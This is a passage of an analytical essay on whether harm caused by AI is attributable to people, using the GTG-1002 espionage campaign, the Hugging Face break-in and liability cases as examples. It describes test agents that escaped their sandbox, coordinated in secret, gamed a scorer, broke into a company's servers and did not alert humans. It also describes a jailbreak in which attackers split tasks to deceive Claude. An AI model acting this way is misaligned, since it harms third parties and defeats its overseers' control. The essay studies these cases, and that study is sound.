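It is also unclear what a model would be preserving. When the computer in the maths experiment shuts down, one run ends, but the model's file remains and other people's runs continue. Replacing a model at a firm does not delete it either. A starving bacterium has no such copy. Anyone who claims that a model acted to preserve itself has to say whether "itself" means the run, the file or the character in the story, and the experiments so far do not show which.

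## An espionage campaign and an attack that no one ordered

The blackmail and shutdown experiments took place in fictional firms and on test computers, but in two other incidents AI agents broke into the systems of real organizations. Soto and Sonnenschein hold that the nefarious consequences of AI are "totally attributable to human agency", so they would describe both attacks in the same way. The attacks are a good test of that claim because people directed only one of them.

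"Attributable" can mean several things, however. Suppose a cook leaves chicken out overnight and the guests fall ill. Nobody intended the illness. Salmonella caused it, but the cook let the bacteria multiply and could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Soto and Sonnenschein regard a bacterium as a genuine agent, yet the cook is the one who should have acted differently. It therefore helps to ask separately who intended a harm, who or what caused it, who could have foreseen it and who could have prevented it.

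### A campaign with people in command

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that runs its model Claude as an AI agent for programming. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, was using the tool to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

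Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and Claude examined the targets' systems for weaknesses. After a person approved the attack, Claude broke in and collected login details. People also authorized the use of those details to go further into a network. Claude then sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence, and a person decided what to keep. Anthropic describes one sequence in which Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, and another in which Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. In both, the operator contributed at most a seventh of the total working time.

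All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company infers how much of the work Claude did from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't explain how it counted a unit of tactical work. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so the human share may have been larger than it estimates. Anthropic also sells Claude, and it argues in the report that the abilities behind the attack make Claude crucial for defence. But the report also includes unflattering details. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

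There is little doubt that the operators intended the spying. They even had to deceive Claude, which Anthropic trains to avoid harmful behaviour. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

Claude's large share of the work does not weaken the human-agency claim. If a terrorist tricks a courier into carrying a bomb all the way to its target, the bombing is still the terrorist's doing, even though the courier is a genuine agent. Similarly, the human-agency claim is right about GTG-1002 because the operators planned the attack and concealed its purpose. The harm would be just as attributable to them if Claude were an agent.

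Anthropic could foresee misuse of this general kind. It had already reported a campaign earlier that summer in which people used Claude for hacking but directed it more closely. It expected such abilities to grow, though it says they grew faster than it expected. It also had some power to prevent the harm. Its monitoring eventually detected the group, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified and notified the affected organizations. Soto and Sonnenschein attribute harm to "designers and users" together, but here the designer was trying to stop the users, so the two had very different kinds of responsibility.

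### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI cites the incident as evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The agents were working on a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a specified weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data known as a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. To contain the agents, it ran them on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but it let them fetch software from an internal store, and they got out through that store.

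- May: while OpenAI was training a research model that it did not intend to release, agents began leaving notes for one another in the store, and some reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this late in the month.
- 26 June to 6 July: agents gained administrator control of the store. An alert on 27 June led security staff to the agents' message board, but the staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity made the store crash. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages.
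- 7 and 8 July: OpenAI restarted the tests and launched tens of thousands of agents. An agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the store, other agents answered, and a new message board formed.
- 10 and 11 July: an agent found Hugging Face login details that were publicly exposed on the internet and shared them. Agents then used previously unknown flaws to get into the company's servers.
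- 12 and 13 July: a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons that outside investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest.
- 16 to 21 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

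### What people set up, and what nobody asked for

OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Nobody told the agents to contact one another, go online or access Hugging Face, but OpenAI had made several choices that encouraged them to do so.

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It had also unintentionally rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that this sort of cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had both become more common during training.

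The choice of tasks mattered too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost fifty times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find the board, and OpenAI had given some of them enough to run for days.

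These conditions did not determine what every agent did. The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents never used the main message board. Some that found it wrote that the attack was unethical and declined to join. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this on the grounds that it would be manipulating a real person. But refusals were rare. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

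Many of the agents had recognized that the attack was outside their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

### Why the agents attacked

METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early press reports had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the specified weakness. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to deceive it.

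METR based this on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but the two accounts are compatible, since most of the agents mentioned both.

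The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they broke into a company to meet a standard that the scorer did not apply. People wrote the test, but no person's goal explains the attack in the way that the operators' goals explain GTG-1002.

METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that this analysis contained errors and that METR did not inspect the classification of motives in detail. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis, set the dates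 the investigators could cover, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum post of the report, thought the terms much too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US transport safety board has after a crash.

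### How far the harm traces back to people

| Question | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who intended the harm? | The operators | No person |
| Who caused it? | The operators, through Claude | The agents, under conditions that OpenAI created |
| Who could have foreseen it? | The operators in detail, Anthropic in outline | OpenAI in outline |
| Who could have prevented it? | The operators, and to some extent Anthropic | OpenAI, and to some extent Hugging Face and others |

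OpenAI wanted its agents to attack software, but not Hugging Face's. The incident therefore resembles an authorized activity that went beyond its limits more than a mechanical breakdown. Whether the agents intended the break-in depends on what intention requires. On List's account, which asks only for beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them, they probably did intend it as a means of passing the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But an agent can intend a break-in as a means to its goal without any malice.

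Soto and Sonnenschein would deny that the agents intended anything. On their view, nobody intended this harm, so "totally attributable to human agency" cannot mean that people wanted it to happen.

It could mean that people caused it. OpenAI's decisions were certainly among the causes, but the people involved were not only "designers and users". Someone had exposed the login details, other companies' software contained the flaws, and the creators of ExploitGym had unintentionally included impossible tasks. The agents also caused some of it by influencing one another. For example, one agent wrote that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on. OpenAI had trained the model to cooperate, but no person wrote or approved the "GO" message.

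The case against OpenAI is stronger on foresight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes many signals that the company missed or failed to act on. An internal team had seen disallowed internet access in May, and the staff who responded to the June alert knew about the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not understand its significance. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies. The cook in the earlier example did not need to know which guest would fall ill to be responsible. Similarly, nobody could have predicted that agents would break into this particular company to learn about a scorer, but OpenAI had good reason to expect that they might escape and cheat.

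OpenAI could also have prevented the attack. Stopping the test in June might have been enough. The company already had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may slightly overstate how well monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI improved its methods after the incident with such behaviour in mind. But the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor would have had plenty of evidence.

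The human-agency claim therefore has to be read more weakly here, as saying that harm is attributable to people if it happened through their negligence, even if they did not intend it. This reading fits part of Soto and Sonnenschein's wording, since they also mention the "human ethical standards" of designers and users, and any decent standard includes taking reasonable care.

The weaker reading does not support the word "totally". OpenAI's negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why the agents went to Hugging Face in search of a scorer. Explaining that requires describing what they were trying to achieve and how they influenced one another. People are also negligent only if they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm. If an AI agent someday does harm despite every reasonable precaution, nobody will have been negligent. Soto and Sonnenschein would then have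 to say either that people are to blame simply for making the system, or that some harm done through AI is nobody's fault.

### Harm without genuine agency

Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that the pressing problem is human misuse of AI, not the creation of artificial agents. They seem to reason that a system with no agency of its own cannot be the real source of danger, so the danger must come from the people behind it. This does not follow, as their own example of viruses shows. They deny that viruses are genuine agents, because a virus cannot produce active behaviour by itself, yet smallpox killed enormous numbers of people. To predict an outbreak, an epidemiologist needs to know how easily the virus spreads and how many people are immune, but not whether the virus has goals.

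An AI system can still be dangerous even though, unlike smallpox, it has makers who can answer for it. If a virus escapes from a laboratory because the staff were careless, the staff are responsible, but the virus is still dangerous. The laboratory needs better procedures, and it needs to know how the virus behaves, since the procedures for a mild virus might be useless against a deadly one.

A simple calculation illustrates how human choices and a system's behaviour combine. If a company launches n agents and each has an independent probability p of starting a break-in, the probability that at least one does so is

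P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20,000 agents and a probability of one in 1,000 for each, a break-in is practically certain. After the incident, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. If p fell exactly a hundredfold, P would drop to about 18 per cent. People decide how many agents to launch and which safeguards to use, but p also depends on the model. The formula applies whether or not the systems are genuine agents. Its assumption that they act independently is too optimistic, because hundreds of agents followed once one had found a way into Hugging Face.

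Soto and Sonnenschein reply that talk of agency directs attention away from the people who can change the outcome, and this is a good practical point. In OpenAI's technical report, "agents" are the subject of sentence after sentence about the attack, while the advice not to stop the test gets one sentence in the account of June. A reader could easily think of OpenAI as another victim. Reprimanding an agent that stopped running in July would be no use, but people can ask OpenAI why the test continued. Many of the remedies are also tasks for people. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a test, and for the most severe alerts it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

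This is a good reason to hold people to account, but not to treat the systems' behaviour as a distraction. OpenAI also plans to train its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. It could hardly have known to teach them this without studying what the agents did.

Other researchers think that goal-directed behaviour is itself the hazard. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has argued against building highly capable systems that pursue goals by themselves, and prefers systems that explain and predict without trying to bring anything about. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A commenter there suggests that if a system tries very hard to complete a task, communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all become useful. The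 attack fits this description. The agents sought login details and control of other computers because these might help them pass the test, and some did so to help the other agents even when their own tasks did not require it.

Bengio's worry applies even to systems that are not genuine agents. A system that reliably works towards a goal can do harm even if the goal came from its training or from a stranger's message, and even if nothing is at stake for it when it fails. Bengio could therefore accept everything Soto and Sonnenschein say about cells. Soto and Sonnenschein could accept much of his advice too, since they want governments to regulate the design of AI as well as its use. The two sides would disagree about whether the danger grows as systems get better at pursuing goals, even if people become no more careless or malicious.

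On this point the evidence favours Bengio. OpenAI itself compares the Hugging Face agents to the boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points. In both cases the company had rewarded something other than what it wanted. The agents could do more harm because they could break into a real company, rather than just crash into other boats in a game. Soto and Sonnenschein might answer that people owe more care when they handle a more powerful tool. That is true, but to know how much more care they owe, people have to find out what the tool tends to do when nobody is directing it.

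## Who is held responsible when an AI system causes harm

Courts have to decide who pays for a harm whether or not philosophers agree about agency. In one well-known case, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to look for a flight from Vancouver. According to a chatbot on the site, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to another page of the site where the airline ruled out claims made after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets there and back at full fare and applied for a partial refund within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

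Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small disputes. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer who alleges negligent misrepresentation must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its information was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in giving that information, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot.

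Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

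Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot had goals of its own, and Air Canada did not tell him what kind of program it was. Even if the chatbot had been a genuine agent, that would not have helped the airline, because employers are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers. The ruling carries limited weight, since a small-claims decision does not bind other courts and Air Canada barely argued the point. It was also an easy case, because one company controlled both the chatbot and the page that contradicted it.

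### California's ban on one defence

California has since enacted a related rule, Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed them. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment, whatever its level of autonomy. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban on this defense as narrow but targeted.

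The law announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) does not make anyone liable by itself, although the announcement presents it as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology develops. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case, and defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. They can also argue that other people or companies were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

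A developer therefore cannot argue that the system acted on its own, but can argue that nobody could have predicted what it did. These arguments are closely related, because a system's autonomy is often the reason nobody could predict its behaviour. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, acknowledges that learning systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers cannot foresee, and that courts may then struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blameworthiness. The statute does not resolve that difficulty. In a Californian lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI could not plead that its agents had acted on their own, but it could dispute how much it should have foreseen.

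### Legal persons that need not be agents

Neither Rivers nor the Californian legislature had to define a genuine agent. The law has long let companies own property and sign contracts in their own names, and held them liable, though philosophers still disagree about whether a company really acts. Fourie (2026) recounts the dispute in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organization chart and decision rules turn individuals' plans into the company's own decisions. Manuel Velasquez replied that only people have conscious minds that can literally hold intentions, so a company can intend something only in an "as-if" sense. Some countries also treat rivers as legal persons, as the website AI Myths notes, although hardly anyone thinks that a river has goals.

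Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create or change them through one's actions. A newborn has legal personhood but hardly any legal agency, since it cannot sign a contract or answer for a crime. Yet it is a genuine agent when it cries or feeds. A being's legal status is therefore poor evidence of whether it is a genuine agent.

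Fourie classifies agency by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He rates each of the eight resulting combinations as conventional, contested or controversial.

| Bearer | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| An individual human | Conventional: an adult who signs a contract | Conventional: an adult who acts for reasons |
| A group of humans | Contested: a people that owes reparations | Contested: a nation that answers for an atrocity |
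| A non-human collective | Conventional: a company that owns property | Contested: a company with moral duties |
| An individual non-human | Controversial: an animal or an AI system with legal duties | Controversial: an AI system with moral duties |

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, because moral agency depends on intentions and inner motives. Legal agency requires less, so the law could grant it to a system without morals. He suggests considering legal agency for highly capable systems whose persistent, autonomous behaviour nobody can adequately attribute to a particular human decision. This would add a layer of accountability, and developers, owners and deployers would remain responsible.

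He is partly responding to the recent break-ins by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which he says nobody has attributed to any particular agent, whether a company or an individual developer. In OpenAI's case, at least, the company itself is a clear candidate, since it had received warnings and could have stopped the test. If people have failed to hold an existing company to account, creating a new kind of defendant is an odd way to fix that.

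The usual objection to giving machines legal status is that it would let their makers escape liability. AI Myths describes a European Parliament proposal to explore a status of "electronic persons" for robots. More than 150 European experts signed an open letter against it, partly over concerns about liability, and the European Commission left the idea out of its AI strategy. In their 2025 conference paper *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for what their products do by having the law treat them as persons.

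Fourie's proposal avoids this objection in theory, because it would not remove anyone's liability. But it is unclear what the additional layer would achieve. An AI system has no money for damages, and a penalty gives it no reason to behave better if nothing is at stake for it. Fourie concedes that someone would still have to work out how to hold such agents accountable and what should happen to them if they misbehave. A legislature could require each system to have a compensation fund, but the owner would have to provide the money, and a legislature can make owners buy insurance without granting AI systems legal agency.

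### Whom people blame

Judgements about what caused a harm, including those made in court, often rest on common sense, so it matters whom ordinary people blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which an AI system and a person both contributed to the hacking of a fictional bank. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without the AI system and without the person.

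In the basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides to hack into bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and Brown 45. Carro and Lagnado measure the size of such differences as

d_z = (mean of the differences) / (standard deviation of the differences)

where each difference is between one participant's ratings of the AI and of Brown. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Here the effect, ignoring its sign, was 0.66 for blame and 0.78 for causation.

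In the next experiment, about 160 people were each given one of three stories. In the first, Brown explicitly orders the AI to break into the bank. In the second, he asks only for money, as before. In the third, he mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence over society.

| What the AI chose | Blame: AI / Brown | Effect size | Causation: AI / Brown | Effect size |
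|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 47 / 87 | 0.96 | 62 / 82 | 0.52 |
| Only the means | 74 / 50 | 0.48 | 80 / 51 | 0.69 |
| The goal and the means | 73 / 49 | 0.44 | 78 / 48 | 0.58 |

Participants blamed Brown more when he ordered the hack, and the AI more when it chose the hack itself. Giving the AI a goal of its own made almost no further difference. The participants seem to have cared about who decided to do something illegal, and much less about whose goal it served. By contrast, philosophers who deny that AI systems are agents often do so because the systems' goals come from someone else.

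Participants also judged people more harshly than machines. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a man for money and he decided to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. In the earlier experiment, the AI that decided to hack the bank received 74.

Another experiment added the company that developed the AI. Participants rated a developer that had ignored worrying test results about as much a cause as the user who ordered the hack. They rated a developer that had skipped the tests about as much a cause as the AI that chose to hack. Adding the developer reduced the ratings for the user but hardly affected those for the AI.

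The final experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his average blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system, although he did the same thing in both stories. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the components, which leaves less for the human. If so, the way a company describes its product could affect how much its users are blamed.

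These judgements are useful evidence about how jurors or voters might react, but they cannot show that an AI system is an agent. In the basic story, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so participants were not asked whether a real system could do so. Blame for Brown can fall by almost half without any change in what he did, so blame for the AI is unlikely to be a reliable measure of its agency. The experiments also all used variants of one story. Earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review gave mixed results. For example, people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, but in an agricultural setting they blamed a robot less than a person or company that made the same decision.

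### The people behind the system

Some critics think that describing AI systems as agents is part of the problem. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio call the failure to see the people and decisions that make an AI system what it is "sociotechnical blindness". In a passage from their article *Reframing AI Discourse*, quoted by AI Myths, they argue that an AI system consists of a computational artefact and the people who make it useful.

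AI Myths illustrates the danger with a headline announcing that AI can now design cities. Researchers had in fact used a program to analyse people's opinions of pictures of streets and alter the unpopular pictures. A reader who thinks that an AI designed the streets by itself is unlikely to ask whose opinions the researchers collected. If most of the respondents were young, white and middle class, the program might encourage gentrification.

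Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, similarly objects to the word "agent" because he thinks it diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build or buy these systems. He is right that even the randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from its developers' decision, but that does not make every answer their decision, just as casino owners who install a roulette wheel do not choose where the ball lands.

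Timaite and Castelle connect the critics' complaint to a theory of agency. They examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s and found that all six included control over behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any kind of accountability to others. They think the other five leave out the essential part, because agency is a status that people grant to those they treat as answerable. On this view, it makes no sense to measure how much agency a model has. They argue that talk of increasingly "agentic" AI could help companies shift blame onto opaque neural networks. They favour a system of licences instead, and note that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars.

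Air Canada's defence failed, but it shows that the worry about blame is reasonable. Still, a company's claim that its chatbot is an agent can be both convenient and true, and Timaite and Castelle's theory makes it surprisingly hard to call the claim false. If agency is a status that people grant, a company that persuaded everyone to hold its chatbot answerable would have made it an agent. Soto and Sonnenschein can reply that this would change people's opinions without changing the chatbot.

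Timaite and Castelle could reply that people would have to hold the chatbot answerable consistently, and that this would be absurd with present models. Blaming a model that doesn't keep learning is pointless, and the explanations it gives afterwards may have little to do with how it produced its answer. These are good reasons, but they are facts about the model, which suggests that answerability depends on what a system can do as well as on how people treat it.

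### When nobody had enough control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn from experience can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm they cause. He reasoned that people are fairly to blame only for what they could control and foresee, and that such a machine may do something neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented. The gap arises if the machine cannot be blamed either. His argument challenges the assumption, common among critics of agency talk, that there is always someone behind the system to blame.

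Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and found that responsibility was a recurring concern. One of the papers holds that responsibility is clearer when people fully control a system and harder to assign when the system is very unpredictable. Another emphasizes the many layers of developers behind a modern AI agent. Having many developers is a different problem from having too little control. When dozens of companies contribute to a product, several may share the fault, and a court needs evidence to work out their shares. In a true responsibility gap, even complete evidence would not show that anyone was at fault.

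Carro and Lagnado think their experiments are evidence against the responsibility gap, because participants still held the developer responsible for what an autonomous system did. But Matthias was asking whether anyone deserves the blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The developers in the stories had also ignored test results or skipped the tests, so the stories contained no responsibility gap. A better experiment would include a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution.

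A stronger reply is that someone chose to release the system. Its makers may not have foreseen the particular harm, but they knew the system was unpredictable, and they could have kept it off the market or limited what it could do. This reply closes many supposed gaps in responsibility, but not all of them, because taking a risk is sometimes reasonable. A company that has properly tested a new medicine knows that an unexpected side effect is still possible, but few people would condemn the company for one that no test could have found.

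People can also try to prevent gaps in responsibility by keeping enough control over AI systems. Cheong and colleagues recommend that software teams decide which choices an AI agent must refer to a human, keep its changes small enough for someone to review, and record who approved them. They leave open whether approving a very large change counts as meaningful control. It probably does not if the reviewer did not have enough time to understand the change. The record would then identify someone to blame without showing that they had a real chance to prevent the harm.

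Where a gap remains, the law can still decide who pays. Under strict product liability, a supplier pays for harm from a defective product even if the supplier was not careless. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for what another does, as an employer is for an employee. AI Myths suggests that both doctrines could apply to AI systems. Applying them would compensate victims and give companies a reason to make their products safer, without having to decide whether the products were agents.

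Strict liability also gives Soto and Sonnenschein a way to keep people answerable when everyone has been careful. A legislature could make the maker pay for all of the harm, and would have good practical reasons to, since the maker profits from the system and can insure against its failures. But the maker would be paying because of a rule about who should bear the cost, and the payment would not show that the maker had done anything wrong or that the system's behaviour was the maker's own.
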